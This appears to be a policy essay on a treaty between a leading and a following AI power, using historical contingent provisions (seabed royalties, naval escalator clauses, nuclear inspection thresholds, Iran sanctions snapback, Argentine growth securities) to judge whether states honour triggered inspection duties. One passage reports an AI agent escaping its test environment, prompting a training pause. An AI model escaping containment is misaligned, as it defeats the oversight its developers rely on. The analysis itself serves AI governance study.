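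One strength of the design was that an outside firm made the calculation, whereas Argentina itself produced the disputed growth figures that determined its debt payments. But each condition that protected investors from a false alarm also delayed the money, and an epidemic does the most damage to countries that respond late. If infections double every week, they grow about 4,000-fold in twelve weeks. AI does not grow like that, but twelve weeks (84 days) is longer than the prepared states' whole timetable and nearly as long as a three-month takeoff.

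The bonds also paid out based on deaths, which result from the danger and come weeks after infections. An equivalent trigger for F and S would require AI to have already caused a serious incident. S could hardly dispute that trigger, but it might come too late to matter.

### A wait before building the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would slow the leader down. A laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger new model help build the next one. The wait is meant to leave time for safety tests, but it would also lengthen T if the decisive system was a successor to the model that set off the trigger.

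If we use F's forecast of T from the start of this section and assume a single wait between the trigger and decisive AI, r would change as follows.

| | No wait | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared states (74 days) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prepared states, three weeks late (95 days) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unprepared states (270 days) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The wait helps most by protecting against small delays. It helps unprepared states less. The 0.6 in the last row depends on a margin of two days.

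All of these figures assume that the leader waits. Amodei proposes American legislation, which would not bind a Chinese laboratory and could give China the lead if it slowed only the American side. A rival would also struggle to check that a developer was not using its finished model for internal research. Outside evaluators working at the company could check, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit some, but the redactions in METR's report show that little of what they learn may reach anyone else.

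Some of the extra time might also be lost later. Larsen and colleagues warn that such delays let unused capability build up, so a laboratory could advance unusually fast once the delay ended. And a ban on using the new model for research would not help if the model could already disarm a rival through cyberattacks.

Companies have shown they can stop for short periods. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. Amodei has announced that Anthropic will delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Both companies acted voluntarily, and neither was about to gain a decisive advantage over a hostile state.

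F and S could tie the length of the wait to inspection instead of setting a fixed period. When the trigger fired, the laboratory would stop using the new model for research until strict inspection was working, so a delay in inspection would no longer mean a missed warning. The leader would then want the inspectors to arrive quickly, but the follower might want to delay them and prolong the halt while it caught up. The treaty would therefore have to stop the follower's research too, or set a deadline for inspections to begin.

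## Have states honoured provisions that depend on events?

The worked bargain used assumed values for h, the probability that both states carry out the stricter terms once the trigger fires. No AI treaty has a trigger yet, so the evidence on h comes from agreements on other subjects. Since 1930 governments have signed provisions that depended on mining profits, rival warships, stocks of nuclear material, the size of an explosion and economic growth. In most of these cases the event happened and required a response.

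### Seabed mining: payments that rose with profits

The closest precedent for F and S is the bargain over the deep seabed, which Sebenius studied before he and Lax recommended trading on different forecasts. In the 1970s, negotiators had to decide what companies would pay a new International Seabed Authority, acting for all countries, to mine metal-rich nodules from the ocean floor. Pal, the secretary of the group negotiating the payments, explained in *Financial Arrangements* (1979) that nobody knew how profitable the mines would be, and that the two sides judged the same risks differently. Developing countries thought a company would face less political risk under an international authority than under an unstable national government. The companies replied that nobody knew how a new authority would behave.

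A royalty on gross revenue would have been the simplest arrangement. But a participant in the talks who spoke alongside Pal recalled that many industrial countries would not accept a charge that companies owed even when they made no profit. These countries wanted the Authority to share the risk. The socialist countries preferred a royalty because their economies had no concept of profit.

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gave seabed mining companies two ways to pay the International Seabed Authority. Under Article 13 of Annex III, a company could pay a royalty of 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Or it could pay a smaller royalty, of 2% and later 4%, plus a share of its net proceeds from mining. That share rose with the year's return on investment, defined as net proceeds divided by the mine's development costs. The Authority would take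 35% of the proceeds up to a 10% return, 42.5% of those between 10% and 20%, and 50% of the rest. Once the company had recovered its development costs with interest, these rates would rise to 40%, 50% and 70%.

For a mine that cost $500 million to develop, the profit share would have worked like this.

| Return in the year | Net proceeds | Authority's share at first | Authority's share after costs are recovered |
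|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | $8.8 million | $10 million |
| 15% | $75 million | $28.1 million | $32.5 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $63.8 million | $80 million |

A government expecting returns of 30% would have valued the early payments at about $64 million a year, while a company expecting 5% would have expected to pay about $9 million. No fixed fee could have satisfied both. Sebenius argued in a 1984 book on the negotiations that the parties' different expectations and attitudes to risk made agreement possible.

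The company controlled the figures that determined its payments, so the drafters tried to limit how it could manipulate them. Independent accountants acceptable to the Authority would audit the books, and the company had to value its sales as if to unrelated buyers. A company that also refined the metals might have moved its profits from the mine to the refinery, so Article 13 counted at least a quarter of its total net proceeds as coming from mining if it produced mainly cobalt, copper and nickel. Either side could take a dispute to binding commercial arbitration. A treaty that relied on a laboratory's own test scores would need similar rules.

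The delegates also used a computer model built at MIT, which estimated how a typical mining venture would fare under different costs, metal prices and payment schemes. They could compare proposals without first agreeing on a forecast. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius examined this and three other negotiations. He found that a credible, independent model can let governments leave entrenched positions without seeming to concede to an opponent, but that models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

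### How the seabed terms changed before anyone mined

According to *Law of the Sea Forum*, President Ronald Reagan declared in 1982 that the United States would not sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of Part XI, which set up the seabed regime. The United States was one of four countries to vote against the convention, Koh (2022) writes in *The United States and the UN Convention*. A doctoral thesis by Kikugawa (2009) reports that the Soviet Union had repeatedly warned Washington against reopening the seabed terms because doing so might also undo the agreement on freedom of navigation.

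The main objection seems to have been to the voting rules for the Authority's council rather than to the payment formula. *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König 2000) used data on the positions of 149 states to work out which voting rules each would have wanted. The results account for the opposition of the main industrial countries in 1982, which expected that under the proposed rules others would make decisions they disliked. F and S could likewise agree on a formula and then disagree about who sits on the panel that applies it.

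The countries that rejected the regime, among them the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy, produced more than 60% of the world's gross national product, and existing law left them free to mine without it. In 1989 the developing countries signalled they were willing to renegotiate. The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) ended the compulsory transfer of mining technology and the limits on production, and gave groups of states with special interests more power in the council. It also replaced paragraphs 3 to 10 of Article 13, which contained the whole schedule of payments, with general principles. Payments should be fair, simple and similar to those for mining on land, and any later change would apply to an existing contract only if the company agreed.

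The profit-sharing terms disappeared before they had produced a payment. Commercial mining had not begun, although a writer in 1974 expected it within a few years. DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020) noted that the industry was approaching a fifth decade of forecasts that put it less than ten years away. Governments' forecasts also still differed. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compared the models that governments were using to argue about new royalty rates. The African model assumed a cobalt price nearly 30% above the next highest forecast, while the Chinese model supported a royalty of no more than 2%.

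The United States had never accepted the terms, so none of this was a breach, but it is evidence about whether powerful states will take on contingent duties at all. The companies that would have owed the largest payments came mostly from industrial countries, and those countries got the terms removed by staying out. Even after that, the United States had still not joined the convention when Koh wrote in 2022, although *Mineral Resources of Stateless Space* judges that the revised regime achieved what Washington had wanted from the beginning. ICAS's *Can Multilateralism Survive Deep Seabed Mining Race?* says the United States now follows its own path, based on domestic law and executive orders.

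The 1994 Agreement contains another contingent provision, which Nauru invoked in June 2021. It allows a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract to require the Authority to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the application and may approve it provisionally. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations. Greenpeace (2026) reports that nobody has yet obtained a commercial mining contract on this basis, and that most states consider commercial mining impossible until the regulations exist. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but nobody disputes that the Authority missed the deadline. A council of 36 states was responsible for the regulations, and none of them would suffer much if the others failed to agree. If F and S left some inspection rules to be written after their trigger fired, they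 could also end up without those rules.

### Naval treaties: permission to build more

The naval treaties of the 1930s had contingent provisions that were triggered several times, and governments acted on them promptly. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, therefore let any of the three limited powers exceed its limits if, in its own opinion, construction by an outside power materially affected its security. It had to notify the other two and give its reasons, and they could then make proportionate increases.

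Britain invoked the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap by the end of the year. No panel ruled on whether the threat was real, and the clause did not require one to. The United States also kept some of its old destroyers.

Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaties, and it walked out of the talks on a successor. The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty without it in March 1936. They wanted to limit battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches but did not want to be outgunned by Japan. Article 4 therefore set the limit at 14 inches but raised it to 16 if any power that had signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan declined to accept it, so the limit rose to 16 inches.

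This trigger was very clear, because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed. Silence counted as refusal, so Japan gained nothing by stalling. American designers had planned their new battleships to carry either 14-inch or 16-inch guns, and they switched to 16-inch. Britain had needed to order its guns earlier and built the *King George V* class with 14-inch ones. The contingent term was equally available to both states, but only the United States could use it at once, because it had planned for either outcome.

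Article 25 of the same treaty released the parties from its limits on ships if an outside power built something larger. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships above the limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to say. At the end of March the three governments announced that they would use the clause, and in June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. They treated Japan's refusal to answer as evidence that it was exceeding the limit, which is a sensible rule for a trigger that depends on a secret programme.

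The response was still late and too small. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced well over 60,000 tons and entered service in December 1941. The first American ship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943. The United States could tolerate the delay because its shipyards could outbuild Japan's many times over.

All of these clauses allowed the parties to do something they already wanted to do, such as build battleships when they feared a rival's. Their record therefore gives little evidence about whether S would admit inspectors. It does suggest that when F and S can choose, they should write triggers that free the threatened state to act instead of obliging the threatening state to act.

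### Nuclear inspections that step up at a threshold

Two nuclear agreements are more like light-first treaties, because crossing a threshold brings in inspectors.

Most states that have renounced nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. In the original version, the suspension lasts until the state has more than a set amount of material, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium, or puts nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The full rules then apply without new negotiation. The state must tell the agency before either happens, and at least six months before it brings material into a facility.

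The weakness of this design is that the state reports on its own trigger while the light rules keep inspectors away. A government that secretly passed the threshold would be breaking the agreement, but the agency would have few means of finding out. The IAEA's governing board recognised this in 2005 and revised the protocol. Under the new version, a state must declare all its nuclear material at the start, report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one, and accept inspections even while below the threshold. A state that has or plans a facility cannot use the protocol. The board had to ask existing holders to accept the change one by one, and some still have the old version. F and S would have similar trouble if they found after signing that light inspections could not detect the trigger.

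Saudi Arabia had the original protocol while it was building a small reactor in Riyadh. The terms allowed it to keep the protocol until the reactor's fuel was about to arrive, but the agency pressed it for years to give it up earlier. In 2024 the Saudi government asked to end the protocol and move to full inspections. That counts as compliance, but refusal would have gained Saudi Arabia very little, because the reactor is for training and research and its fuel would have been hard to buy without inspections.

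The other agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, bound two rivals of roughly equal strength. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. They could not agree on how to check, and the treaty stayed unratified for sixteen years. A protocol signed in June 1990 made inspection rights depend on the planned yield of each test. Above 35 kilotons, the other side could send inspectors to the site to examine the rock, which affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the yield directly, using a cable buried close to the explosive.

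The state preparing the test decided what yield to declare, so it controlled the trigger, but it could not exploit this very far. The thresholds were far below the limit that the two governments cared about, so a state that declared a 60-kiloton test as 45 would have avoided a measurement and gained almost nothing. To gain something worthwhile, it would have had to understate the yield by enough for seismometers in other countries to detect the discrepancy.

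The two sides had also rehearsed in August and September 1988, when each brought its measuring equipment to the other's test site and recorded an explosion there. After the protocol took effect in December 1990, the United States admitted Soviet specialists as promised to measure a test in Nevada in September 1991, and admitted Russian specialists the following year. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990, so it never had to admit Americans under the new terms. The evidence of compliance with the protocol therefore covers only the American side, and comes from years when relations between the two countries were unusually good.

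This is the most encouraging case for F and S. Two nuclear rivals agreed on a written threshold, and when one of them crossed it, that state opened one of its most secret sites to the other. But neither could have gained a lasting advantage by refusing inspectors, because both already had thousands of warheads and one more test above 50 kilotons would not have changed the balance between them.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

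The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let one side trigger the return of UN sanctions against the will of others. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The deal therefore let any participating state notify the council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

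Each complaining state judged for itself whether Iran had failed to meet its commitments. In August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the trigger. American lawyers relied on the fact that the resolution listed the United States by name as a participant. Nearly all the other members of the Security Council replied that a state that had left the deal could no longer use the trigger, and the attempt failed. A sentence saying whether a state loses this right when it withdraws would have prevented the dispute.

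Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, above the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67%, and had stopped much of its cooperation with inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four members in favour and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed by the same vote a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

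Iran, Russia and China called the step legally void. They argued that the three European governments had themselves failed to deliver the deal's economic benefits and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Iran also maintained that it had lawfully exceeded the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal. The European Union and Britain restored their sanctions within days, and Japan and Turkey also took measures. Russia and China refused to recognise that the old resolutions were in force again.

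Whether states honoured this provision is disputed. The legal mechanism worked as its designers intended, and two permanent members of the council could not stop it. But sanctions work only if governments apply them, and Iran's most important remaining partners said they would not. F and S could copy the reversed vote, so that strict inspection would start unless both agreed to stop it. The leader could then no longer block the ruling, but it could still keep inspectors out of the data centre and justify doing so by disputing the other side's right to trigger the inspection.

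Iran was also much weaker than the states that acted against it. The same procedure would work very differently if the state in breach were the United States or China.

### Argentina's growth-linked securities

In 2005 Argentina restructured the debt it had defaulted on four years earlier. Creditors accepted large losses and in return received securities that would pay out if the economy recovered strongly. Argentina would owe money for any year in which both its output and its growth rate exceeded the levels the contract set for that year. It would pay 5% of the output above the contract's level, up to a lifetime maximum. The securities were much like an earn-out, with economic growth in place of a company's profits.

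Argentina's own statistics office produced the figures that determined whether payment was due. The conditions were met for several years, and Argentina paid about $10 billion in all, probably more than accurate figures would have required. From 2007 the government was widely believed to be understating inflation, which reduced what it owed on other bonds but also made real growth look higher. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for the quality of its data on prices and output.

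For 2013, the contract required growth of about 3.2% to trigger a payment. Early official figures suggested growth of almost 5%, and investors expected more than $3 billion. In March 2014 the government introduced a new series with a different base year. This series showed growth of 3.0%, and the government paid nothing.

The new series may well have been more accurate. A state that controls a measurement can change the result without inventing a number, by choosing when to adopt a defensible reform. If the treaty's trigger were a score on a named test, S could find real flaws in the test shortly before its own laboratory passed, and replace it with a better test that the laboratory failed.

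Creditors sued, and in April 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina had misapplied the contract's rule for adjusting to a new base year. The court awarded holders of the euro securities about €1.3 billion. Argentina appealed and lost. A judge in New York dismissed a parallel claim on procedural grounds. The creditors had an independent court, a contract that let them sue a government, and foreign assets to pursue. Even so, a first judgment on one missed payment took nine years, and F would have less than nine weeks in a short takeoff.

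### Comparing the cases

| Provision | Who controlled the trigger | Who had to act | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed profit shares | The mining company, subject to audit | Companies, mostly from industrial states | Arbitrators | States replaced the terms before anyone mined |
| Seabed two-year rule | Any state sponsoring an applicant | The Authority's council | Nobody, in practice | The council missed the deadline |
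| Naval escalator clauses | Each party, in its own opinion | Nobody, since the clauses gave permission | Nobody needed to | Parties used them |
| Limit on gun size | Japan | Nobody | Nobody needed to | The limit rose |
| Small quantities protocols | The state holding the material | The same state | The IAEA and the Security Council | Saudi Arabia moved to full inspections |
| 1990 test ban protocol | The state planning the test | The same state | The other party, by retaliating | The United States admitted inspectors |
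| Sanctions on Iran | Any state in the nuclear deal | All UN members | Each government, at home | Sanctions returned, but China and Russia rejected them |
| Argentine securities | Argentina's statistics office | Argentina | Courts in London and New York | Argentina paid for years, then lost a lawsuit |

Control of the trigger mattered less than one might expect. Under the test ban protocol, the state that had to act also controlled the trigger, and it still complied. It helped that outsiders could roughly check whether the state was telling the truth, and that it had little to gain from a lie too small to notice. Argentina's creditors could check the figures too, but a difference of a fraction of a percentage point was worth billions, and such a large payoff from a small change encourages manipulation. F and S could reduce that incentive by increasing inspection in steps as test scores rose,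 so that no single point on the test mattered much.

The strength of the state that owed the duty seems to have mattered more. Saudi Arabia and Argentina were both open to outside pressure, though Argentina resisted it. When the burden would have fallen on the strongest states, as in seabed mining, they refused the terms in advance and the others gave way. The United States did accept a burden under the test ban protocol, but that burden fell equally on its rival.

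Enforcement, where it existed, was slow. It worked best when the injured states could protect themselves without help, as the naval powers did by building larger ships.

### What carries over to a decisive technology

These few cases cannot give a value for h. They are not a random sample, and even counting them would require deciding whether the sanctions on Iran are in force. The count would also omit states that escaped a duty without breaking it. Japan left the naval treaties lawfully after giving two years' notice, and the United States never joined the seabed regime. In both cases, the state that the others most wanted to bind was not bound. The earlier suggestion that F and S suspend the right to withdraw once the trigger fires would not have stopped Japan, which left before its rivals had anything to respond to. A long notice period that applies from the first day would protect better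 against such an exit.

The table also contains no state that could have made itself safe from all retaliation by refusing. Every government in it expected to keep needing trade, credit, allies or a rival's restraint. The same would be true of F and S after a false alarm or early in a slow takeoff, but not of a leader that expects to be safe from all retaliation within three months. The record is therefore most informative about the futures in which F has the least at stake.

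This could divide the two states again. Suppose both conclude from the history that compliance would be 80% likely in a slow decisive takeoff and 30% likely in a fast one. These figures are invented, like the earlier assumption that the trigger gives timely warning in 90% of slow takeoffs and 30% of fast ones. Strict inspection would then start in time in 72% of slow takeoffs and 9% of fast ones. F thinks four-fifths of decisive takeoffs would be fast, so its overall figure for r × h is about 0.22, well below the 0.36 at which it would sign a light-first treaty. S thinks four-fifths would be slow, so its figure is about 0.59. S could cite the Soviet specialists in Nevada as proof that rivals keep such promises, and F could accept this evidence and still refuse to sign.

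The naval clauses suggest a partial remedy, which is to give the follower responses that do not need the leader's consent. If the leader turned inspectors away, the treaty could free the follower to resume its own programme, and could commit third countries in advance to stop supplying the leader with chips and chipmaking machines. But the freedom to build helped the United States against the *Yamato* because it had a larger industry than Japan and several years to use it. A follower in a fast takeoff would have neither, so it would need the supply measures to start at the first refusal, before the parties had agreed on whether the trigger had been met.
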